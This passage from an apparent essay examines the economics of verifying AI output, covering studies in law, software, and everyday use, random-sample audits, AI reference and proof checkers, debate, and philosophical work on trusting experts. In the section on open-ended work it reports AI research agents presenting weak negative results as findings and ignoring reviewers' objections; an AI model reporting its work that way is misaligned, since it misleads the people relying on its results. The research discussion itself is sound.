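Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that AI's net value to lawyers is often negligible, because each gain in efficiency brings a matching need to check the output by hand. Lawyers need to check because AI tools have no built-in connection to the facts and don't show how they reach their answers, and because lawyers have a strict duty not to mislead a court.

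Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* illustrates the argument with an invented example. An AI system does ten hours' worth of legal research and cites 25 cases. The lawyer has to confirm that each case exists and supports the point, which the columnists think could take eight hours or more, or about 19 minutes per case. At five minutes per case, checking would take about two hours and the AI would save about eight of the ten hours. The conclusion therefore depends on the checking time per case, which nobody measured in the example.

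Yuvaraj didn't measure it either, and calls the paradox a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). In a reply on Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner objects that lawyers have always had to verify the work of juniors and experts, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. A reader disagreed in the comments, saying that traditional research methods lead to real cases, whereas a lawyer using AI can waste a long time looking for a case the system invented and also has to worry about what it left out.

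Omissions may be harder to check. A lawyer can look up a cited case, but confirming that no important case is missing can mean repeating the research. Fok and Weld described this one-sided verifiability, which makes *c* almost as large as the effort of doing the work.

The best measurements so far favour AI. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned advanced law students to work with a legal research tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or without AI. The tools improved work quality and raised productivity in five of six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. These were 2024 tools, and current ones are much stronger. But students in an experiment don't risk a judge's reprimand for citing an invented case, so they may check less than a practising lawyer would. The trial is good evidence against a general claim that AI has little value in legal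 work, but weaker evidence about court documents, Yuvaraj's main concern.

### Software

The data on time are better for software. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run trials in which experienced developers worked on their own projects and were allowed to use AI on randomly chosen tasks. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). According to a summary of that trial quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output.

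If that 9% refers to the tasks done with AI, a job that would have taken 100 minutes took 119, and about 11 of those were spent reviewing and cleaning up. That is more than half of the extra 19 minutes, but the job would still have taken 108 minutes if checking had taken no time.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones finished 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. The times include the developer's own checking, as a comparison with unaided work should, but not the time colleagues spend reviewing the code afterwards.

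The time people spend checking AI work may be growing. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of frequent AI users said AI had not reduced the time they spent on code review. One participant complained that coworkers save time by generating code and documents that other people have to correct. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. By the second survey, 82% reported spending less time writing code, and developers on average reported spending less time on five of six tasks, all except reviewing.

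*Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites records on 22,000 developers from the vendor Faros AI. Individual productivity gains persisted, while review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster. These growth rates don't show whether reviewers lost more hours than the writers saved, because reviewing and writing may have started from very different amounts of time.

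Many developers choose quick checks. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that AI agents produce, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), about 53% of scientists who program described running the code to see whether it worked, 19% described reading it, and 3% described using a set of tests.

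Running a program takes little effort and reveals crashes, but a program can run without crashing and still calculate the wrong thing. In the terms of the rule, both *c* and *d* are low. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about AI-assisted programming. Only 25% said they read every line before running it, and all but one had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who said they read more carefully reported this less often (*ρ* = −.53). The survey relies on memory, and people who read carelessly may also notice fewer of their bugs, which would make the true relationship stronger.

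### Everyday use

Nobody has comparable time data for ordinary chatbot users, but *Alignment Debt* asked 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria whether they verified outputs. Among those who had trouble with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they did, compared with 80.8% of the others. Expensive mobile data, slow connections and a shortage of local reference sources make each check slower or more expensive. The people who get the least reliable answers may therefore also spend the most time and money checking them, though the survey didn't measure either.

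*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) describes checking as work that never ends. The researchers interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university, all but one of whom used language models. Typically, a student became aware of a risk through a mistake, adopted a precaution such as a checking routine, and then found a reason to accept the remaining risk until the next mistake. The researchers call this "invisible labor" because records of how often people use a tool don't show it. Working without AI would have taken extra hours, but students also kept using tools they distrusted partly because they feared falling behind colleagues who used them. Some non-native speakers of English also saw the tools as a way to compete on equal terms.

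People who have little means of checking an AI's work can still have a lot at stake. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 accounts on Reddit of people using AI for legal problems. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other Reddit users before acting. Most didn't mention checking the answers. Some of them may have checked without saying so, but a thorough check might have required a lawyer they couldn't afford.

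*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. Skipping the check may be sensible for an email to a colleague. But more than half also reported mistakes at work caused by relying on AI too much, so at least some of the skipped checks would have been worth making.

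### Confidence in checking and the ability to check

To apply the rule, people need to know *d*, how good they are at catching mistakes. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each time, participants tackled four problems and could use ChatGPT. The problems ranged in difficulty from finding 20% of 150 to maximising a profit under several constraints. The table gives the results for the hardest problem.

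| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the solution was right | 63.6% | 81.3% | 93.8% |
| Said they could prove it | 66.7% | 63.6% | 80.0% |
| Answered correctly | 50.0% | 46.7% | 47.8% |

Confidence rose by 30 percentage points while accuracy stayed about the same. If the percentages in the last column described the same people, almost a third of them would have claimed they could prove a wrong answer.

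The confidence and accuracy figures may not describe the same people. According to the paper, the questionnaire asked about confidence only if someone had used ChatGPT, while the accuracy figure covers all 23 answers. Another table in the paper lists accuracy in the third survey as 13%, although its count of 11 right answers out of 23 gives 47.8%. The study also had no control group and did not test whether participants could find a mistake in someone else's solution.

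The share of participants who thought they could check a solution to difficult problems in general rose from 85.7% to 91.4%, then fell to 68.1%. So people may doubt their ability to check in general and still feel sure about a specific answer. The samples were small and changing, so the study is only weak evidence for this.

People can also misjudge *p*. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students and found that those who had come across invented citations reported checking more often. That is reasonable, but people learn only from the mistakes they notice. A user who catches half of a system's mistakes will estimate a 4% error rate as 2%, and may stop checking too soon. Auditing a random sample of outputs would give a better estimate.

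### Human checking as a scarce resource

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on human time and experience. In this theory, economic growth depends less on how much AI can produce than on how much of its output people can afford to verify.

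| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The danger is the Runaway Risk Zone, where a company can profit from using unchecked work because it keeps the savings while other people bear part of the harm. In the first tax example, a check costs $5 and prevents $8 of losses. If a company had to pay for the check but bore only half of each loss, checking would save it only $4, so it would skip the check even though the total losses prevented exceed the cost.

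Open-source software offers some evidence that human review isn't keeping up with the amount of code being written. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations involved in AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%, while the number of review comments per thousand lines fell. However, the code may have needed fewer corrections, or reviewers may have moved some of their discussion elsewhere.

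Catalini and colleagues' theory assumes that human limits keep verification expensive. That isn't true of every kind of work, since Lean can check very long proofs. They also call for investment in better checking tools, which could move some work into the safe zone.

### Keeping the skill to check

Catalini and colleagues also predict that fewer people will be able to check AI's work, a problem they call the Missing Junior Loop. Professionals develop judgement by doing routine work early in their careers, and if AI takes over that work, fewer of them will become experts who can catch its mistakes.

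How much this matters depends on what a check requires. Someone who has never solved a maze can still see that a path crosses a wall. But a senior lawyer who notices that an argument overlooks an important case is probably drawing on years of research done by hand.

The evidence on skill loss is thin. In the surveys by Hümmer and colleagues, the share of participants who felt able to solve difficult problems on their own fell from 90% to 73%, but this measures confidence rather than skill, and the participants changed between surveys. Some of the graduate students interviewed by Viana and colleagues worried that their abilities were declining. Respondents in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* had similar concerns about junior programmers who rely heavily on AI, and only 1.7% disagreed that such juniors would end up with a fragile understanding of how code works.

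By contrast, in a randomised study of about 100 law students, those who had used AI to combine legal sources later did better at a legal analysis that everyone had to complete without it, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The researchers suggest that AI gave them a stronger foundation for the later task, though the students may have understood this one set of sources better without becoming better lawyers. When everyone then used AI to revise their memos, some of the stronger drafts got worse, which suggests that even capable students didn't always recognise a bad revision.

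The study covered one sequence of tasks, so it can't show what happens to someone who relies on AI for ten years. To find out, researchers would have to follow people over a long period and regularly test them on work containing known mistakes.

### Who pays for checking

A provider can add a source link to an answer with almost no effort, but each user has to spend time following it. A user who doesn't follow it can be blamed for missing a mistake in the answer. The link then protects the provider more than it informs the user, like the medical consent form that O'Neill criticised.

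Leaving the checking to users is also inefficient. If 1,000 people ask the same question about tax law and each spends $5 checking the answer, they spend $5,000 in total. The provider could check the answer once, correct it and spare them most of that cost. But the provider can't check everything, since only the woman has her receipts.

Experts benefit more than novices from the same link. Suppose an accountant can check a deduction for $2 and catches 90% of mistakes, while a novice needs $10 worth of time and catches 40%. With a 5% error rate and a $200 loss from each uncaught mistake, the accountant gains $7 on average by checking and the novice loses $6. The novice is therefore right not to check, but remains exposed to every mistake. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 38.8% of respondents said senior developers benefit most from AI in programming, and 19.8% said juniors do. The skin-disease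 study in *Nature Medicine* found a similar divide between doctors and the public.

Legal liability can return some of the cost to whoever sells the work. Yuvaraj mentions that the consultancy Deloitte had to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that allegedly contained AI-generated mistakes. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make companies pay for the harm their AI systems cause. They also want public funding for the tools and reliable data that checking requires. Liability would give companies a reason to make checks that currently benefit other people more than them. It could also lead companies to withhold useful systems or write contracts that make the user responsible.

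### Selective checking and staged inspection

Users can check less by saving their effort for the cases that matter. At a 2% error rate, the $5 check in the tax example is worthwhile for any deduction where a mistake would cost more than about $313. Many people already work this way. Several developers in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said they review code for a finished product more strictly than internal or experimental code. A participant in the study by Ryser and colleagues trusted ChatGPT completely "if it's ok to be wrong" and less when the answer had to be correct.

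People can also change how they check. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 code reviewers to rank eight activities by how much time they spent on each. Running the program or exploring how it behaved ranked about one place higher on average for AI-written code than for human-written code, while governance tasks ranked about the same. The ranks show how reviewers divided their time, but not whether they spent more time overall or caught more bugs.

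Staged inspection starts with a quick look at everything and saves the full check for whatever seems doubtful. Suppose a quick look costs the woman $1 per deduction and flags 70% of the wrong deductions and 10% of the right ones. She then makes the $5 check only on flagged deductions, where it still catches 80% of mistakes.

| | Mistakes caught | Net saving per deduction, 5% wrong | Net saving per deduction, 2% wrong |
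|---|---|---|---|
| Full check of everything | 80% | $3.00 | −$1.80 |
| Quick look, then full check of flagged items | 56% | $3.95 | $0.68 |

Staged inspection is the better choice at both error rates, and it makes checking worthwhile even for the more reliable assistant. But it misses 44% of mistakes instead of 20%, so it is a poor choice if a single mistake could be disastrous. It also works only if the quick look is informative. If the quick look flagged 10% of wrong deductions and 10% of right ones, she would lose 70 cents per deduction at the higher error rate.

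Good design can reduce the effort of both stages, as the selected passages did in the CSIRO experiment. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a system for food scientists who ask a chatbot about links between foods, chemicals and diseases. The system shows a summary of the evidence before the answer. A user who sees something odd can open the individual facts, then the searches that found them, and finally the sentences in the original papers. They can also correct the evidence and have the chatbot answer again.

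Six people with experience in food science tried it. Some traced discrepancies to the evidence or to a search that had matched the wrong term, and some used their own knowledge to recognise that the database was incomplete. The study was too small and qualitative to show how much time the stages save or how many mistakes they let through. Lee and colleagues also found that if a fact was missing from the evidence and the user didn't already know it, nothing on the screen could reveal the gap, and adding more stages wouldn't change that.

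## What can be done when users cannot check the work?

Even with better tools and more time, users can't always check AI work, and the right response depends on what prevents them. Sometimes they can't check a prediction because the outcome depends partly on chance. If a tool estimates that a defendant has a 70% chance of reoffending, finding out whether the defendant reoffends won't show whether 70% was the right figure.

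In other cases, somebody could check the answer, but the user can't. The woman with the tax assistant may not know the rules on foreign income. A loan applicant can't see the records a bank's system used, because they contain other people's private information. A reviewer with 10,000 documents could check any one of them, but not all. A doctor in an emergency may have one minute for a check that takes an hour.

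The hardest case is work that no person, however skilled or patient, and no program can check. Size alone doesn't make work this hard to check, since Lean can check a proof that is too long for anyone to read.

### Open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI is weakest at the kind of work people find hardest to check.

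Their evidence comes from an experiment that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, web access and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

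The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Working code didn't reveal this problem, but the reviewers could recognise it because they had spent months on the same questions.

Ordinary peer review is less dependable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

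Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have come out since. The method also requires experts who already have an answer, so it can measure how good a system is at research but can't check the system's answer to a question nobody has solved.

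### Checking a random sample

When there is too much work to check in full, people can thoroughly check a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen outputs are all correct, they can be 95% confident that the system's error rate is below about 1%. More generally, if *n* checks find no mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n* at the same confidence level. The total number of outputs hardly matters, so 300 checks are almost as informative about a million outputs as about 10,000.

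This calculation assumes that the checker recognises every mistake. If the checker catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25%.

An error rate of 1% still means 10,000 mistakes in a million outputs, and the average doesn't show how serious they are. Suppose one tax return in 10,000 contains a mistake that would bankrupt the taxpayer. A sample of 300 returns has only a 3% chance of including one, and auditors would have to check about 30,000 returns without finding such a mistake to show that they are rarer than that. Auditors also can't learn much from the sample about what happens after the tax law changes or the developer updates the model.

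Auditors can learn more from each check by grouping the outputs first. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's answers by its confidence scores, sampled each group at random, and weighted the results by group size. The scores don't need to be accurate, because they only determine the groups.

In a simulated audit, GPT-5.5's answers to a set of exam questions, 80.5% of which were right, were grouped by confidence level. When larger groups got proportionally more of the 200 human checks, the accuracy estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points. Sampling every group equally raised the typical error to 4.6 points, because it used too many checks on confidence levels that rarely occurred. A simple random sample of 200 would typically be off by about 2.8 points, so grouping helps a little if the samples are proportional, but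 equal samples are worse than not grouping at all.

### AI systems as checkers

An AI checker can read far more than a person can, but a person usually has to examine whatever it flags. Its value therefore depends heavily on how many false alarms it raises.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested tools that look for invented or inaccurate references in academic papers. An audit had found invented references in 53 of the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. If *p* is the share of references that are wrong, and *H* and *F* are again the shares of wrong and right ones rejected, then the share of alarms that are correct is

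*pH* / [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*].

The researchers take 2% as a realistic share of bad references. The table applies the rates they measured to 1,000 references, of which 20 would be bad.

| Checker | Bad references flagged, of 20 | Good references flagged, of 980 | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 151 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |
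| Two-stage system | 20 | 36 | 35% |

About nine in ten of Claude Opus 4.7's alarms would be false, so an alarm is weak evidence against an author. The alarms would still save work, because a person could find 18 of the 20 bad references by looking up the 169 flagged ones instead of all 1,000. But alarms become less reliable as bad references become rarer. If only 0.2% of references were bad, about one in 86 of the model's alarms would be correct.

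Access to databases didn't solve the problem. With access, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of bad references, up from 84%, but it also flagged 48% of good ones, up from 41%. It tended to treat a reference as invented if even one database didn't list it, although every database has gaps.

The two-stage system avoids much of this by having a conventional program settle the clear cases and pass only the uncertain ones to a language model. Its results probably overstate how well it works, since the researchers developed the program alongside the test. All these tools check only a reference's details, such as its title and authors, so they would accept a real paper even if it contradicts the claim it is cited to support.

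Sometimes few of an AI system's answers are correct. It might write 100 proofs of a difficult theorem, only one of them valid, and experts don't have time to read them all. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a filter that rejects as many invalid proofs as it can while losing no more than a fixed share of valid ones. One part searches the whole proof and then smaller pieces of it for possible errors. Another checks whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.

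If *v* is the share of proofs that are valid, the number that experts read for each valid one they find is

1 + (1 − *v*)(1 − *H*) / [*v*(1 − *F*)].

When 1% of proofs are valid, experts without a filter must check an average of 100 proofs to find a valid one. On a set of research-level problems, with at most 5% of valid proofs lost, having a model vote repeatedly on each whole proof would reduce that number to about 68. The two-part filter would reduce it to 45, or 40 after extra training. Across three sets of problems, the two-part filter sent experts 46% fewer invalid proofs than voting did, and 57% fewer after the extra training.

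The filter also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it checked, and it helped settle three open conjectures in advanced mathematics, with proofs that experts confirmed. However, the researchers chose the 5% setting using problems with known answers. On a new kind of problem, the filter might discard valid proofs more often, and experts wouldn't notice unless they also read a random sample of the rejected proofs.

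AI judges are less useful for measuring a system's overall accuracy, because people first have to measure how often the judge is wrong. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairings. Even under favourable assumptions, the judge reduced the number of human checks needed in only 6 pairings. On a second set of questions, which included images, it did not reduce the number in any pairing.

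A judge can look accurate by accepting most answers from a system that is usually right. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but a judge that accepted every answer would have been correct about 80% of the time. Measuring GPT-5.5's accuracy with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge would have taken about four times as many human checks as a direct audit.

### Critiques and debate

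An AI critique can make a person's task easier by naming an error to look for. Nie and colleagues found this effect in a model, which scored 0.68 at telling valid proofs from invalid ones and 0.90 at judging specific suspected errors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experiment didn't test people, but they may benefit in the same way, since a reader who would never notice a missing case might recognise it once a critique points it out.

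A critique also helps only if someone acts on it. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues sent their papers to AI reviewers dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. A person who read those reviews might have stopped the projects early, even without the expertise to write them.

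In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) analyses the human version of the judge's problem, asking how a novice can choose between two specialists who disagree. The novice can't assess their technical claims but may notice that one of them answers every objection and the other doesn't. That is a sign of greater expertise, though not direct evidence for that specialist's conclusion.

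Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide to who knows more, because a skilled debater can produce them without knowing more than the opponent. The warning applies strongly to language models, which can argue fluently for wrong answers. A debate is more useful if it narrows the disagreement to something the judge can check, such as a quotation or a sum.

### Who checks the checker?

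A user who relies on an AI checker has to trust it, and would have to trust a second checker too. Agreement between the systems is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes.

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. An answer that passes is 97.6% likely to be right. Now suppose the checker learned from data similar to the system's and shares the error behind half of the wrong answers, so it always accepts that half and 20% of the other wrong answers. An answer that passes is only 93.1% likely to be right. Requiring answers to also pass a second checker that shares the same error would raise this to 93.3%. If answers instead had to pass two checkers like the first, with independent errors, the figure would be 99.5%.

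Goldman makes a similar point about a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers don't make the guru's opinion more credible, just as a rumour is no more credible after more people have repeated it. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind these examples isn't true in general. One reason to agree with Coady is that followers may have chosen their leader carefully, which would be some evidence of the leader's competence. Agreement among copies of one model doesn't provide this evidence, because it doesn't result from a choice of whom to follow.

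AI checkers may also check less over time. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had AI agents play a game in which checking a teammate's work cost a coin and acting on a wrong answer could be fatal. When one teammate was always right, four of the six models checked 60% to 85% less than they did without memory of earlier games. Checking less was sensible in the game, where a model that kept checking lost mainly because it failed to act in time. But a second AI system may therefore provide less protection once the first has built up a good record.

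Other models check needlessly. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, had seven models decide when to rely on a partner and when to pay for a test. A test is worth paying for only if its result could lead to a better decision. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every step in 314 of 324 scenarios, but the other six often bought needless tests. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have been useless even if they had been free. Likewise, before commissioning an audit, a hospital should know what result would make it stop using the system.

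### Depending on what other people know

The regress is much older than AI. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) observes that a patient can check a doctor by asking other doctors, but this only extends the patient's reliance on experts. Hardwig thinks this reliance is unavoidable and can be rational. A person can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, without having or even understanding the expert's evidence.

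Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a particular number. If people could know only what they had checked for themselves, nobody would know the paper's result. Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself".

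A layperson can still reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is protecting colleagues. When the best experts disagree, Hardwig advises laypeople to suspend judgement if they can.

Goldman objects that reliance on experts need not be as blind as Hardwig makes it sound. Novices can consider the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, credentials and other appraisals, possible bias, and track records. A track record is especially useful when a novice can recognise success without understanding the method. A taxpayer who can't follow an argument about foreign income can still find out whether the tax office accepted similar returns. Using these signs can also take expertise, since an outsider may not know which credentials indicate competence.

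Philosophers disagree about how much of this carries over to AI. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) treats choosing among AI "pseudoexperts" as a counterpart to choosing among human ones. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) sees an important difference. Scientists trust colleagues who can take responsibility for their work, and rely on instruments that some responsible person understands. Koskinen argues that nobody fully understands how some AI systems reach their results, so nobody can take responsibility for them in the usual way.

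Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science depends on trust between people but denies that it requires full transparency about AI. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample. Scientists can compare its predictions with shapes measured in a laboratory without understanding every step inside it. That reply works well where such measurements exist, but Koskinen's worry remains serious for answers that nobody can test, because then neither understanding nor results can support relying on the AI.

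### Calibrated trust as a fallback

When users can't check a particular answer, Lee and See's goal of calibrated trust makes sense again, because users can still decide whether to use the system for that kind of task.

To make that decision well, the user needs a track record from the same task, under similar conditions and with the same version of the system. For predictions, the record should compare the stated chances with what happened. If a tool is well calibrated, then among 100 defendants given a 70% chance of reoffending, about 70 will reoffend. Luck alone could easily put the number between 61 and 79, so 100 cases are too few to tell a true chance of 70% from one of 65%. The tool also has to distinguish between people who are more and less likely to reoffend. A tool that gave every defendant the average rate would look perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the user decide individual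 cases.

Independent testing matters because the provider benefits from a good result. An outside auditor can choose the test cases and, with the right legal access, examine evidence that users can't see. The public then relies on the auditor, but one auditor can protect thousands of people who couldn't have checked the work themselves.

Someone also has to answer for mistakes by paying for the harm and correcting or withdrawing the system. This gives weaker protection when the harm is hard to trace or money can't repair it.

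In all this, the provider supplies evidence of reliability, as O'Neill recommends, and people's trust can rise or fall with that evidence. This is different from designing a system to reach a chosen level of trust.

### Choosing a response

Even a good record may not justify using a system for a task where one mistake would be disastrous. In such cases, designers and users can change the task or how they act on the result.

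Users can narrow the task until someone can check it. For example, instead of asking the assistant to minimise her tax, a user could ask for a list of possible deductions, each with its receipt and the relevant rule. She would give up some of the savings, perhaps including a clever arrangement she could never have assessed.

They can also make actions reversible. Suppose a mistake on her return costs $200 if nobody notices it, but only $20 if she can correct it in time. If 60% of mistakes are noticed in time, the average cost of a mistake falls from $200 to 0.6 × $20 + 0.4 × $200 = $92. If none are, being able to correct the return saves nothing, so there must also be some way to find out that an action went wrong.

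A provider can tell users that they cannot check an output. This is more honest than attaching links that don't settle the question, but it helps only people who can act on the warning, for example by asking an accountant.

The last option is not to delegate the task. This makes most sense when mistakes would be serious and irreversible and there is no relevant track record. But a person doing the task may be less accurate than the system and just as hard to check. For example, judges can't verify their own predictions about reoffending either, so the fair comparison is between the judge's track record and the tool's.

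| Why the user can't check | What suits it best | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is partly chance | A long record comparing predictions with outcomes | Whether this prediction will come true |
| The user lacks expertise | An accountable expert, or a narrower task | Whether the expert is competent and unbiased |
| There is too much work | Random audits, with AI filters to direct human attention | Rare but grave errors |
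| Time is short | Testing beforehand, reversible actions and a later check | Harm done before the later check |
| The evidence is private | An independent auditor with access to it | Whether the auditor did the job well |
| No person can assess the work | Small reversible trials with measurable results, or no delegation | Whether the work is sound where nobody can test it |

Several of these reasons often apply at once. On the night of the deadline, the woman may have neither the expertise to check how the return handles her foreign income nor the time to find an accountant. She could ask for an extension, or file now and have an accountant review the return while she can still amend it. A warning that the assistant is unreliable on foreign income would have been more useful a month earlier.
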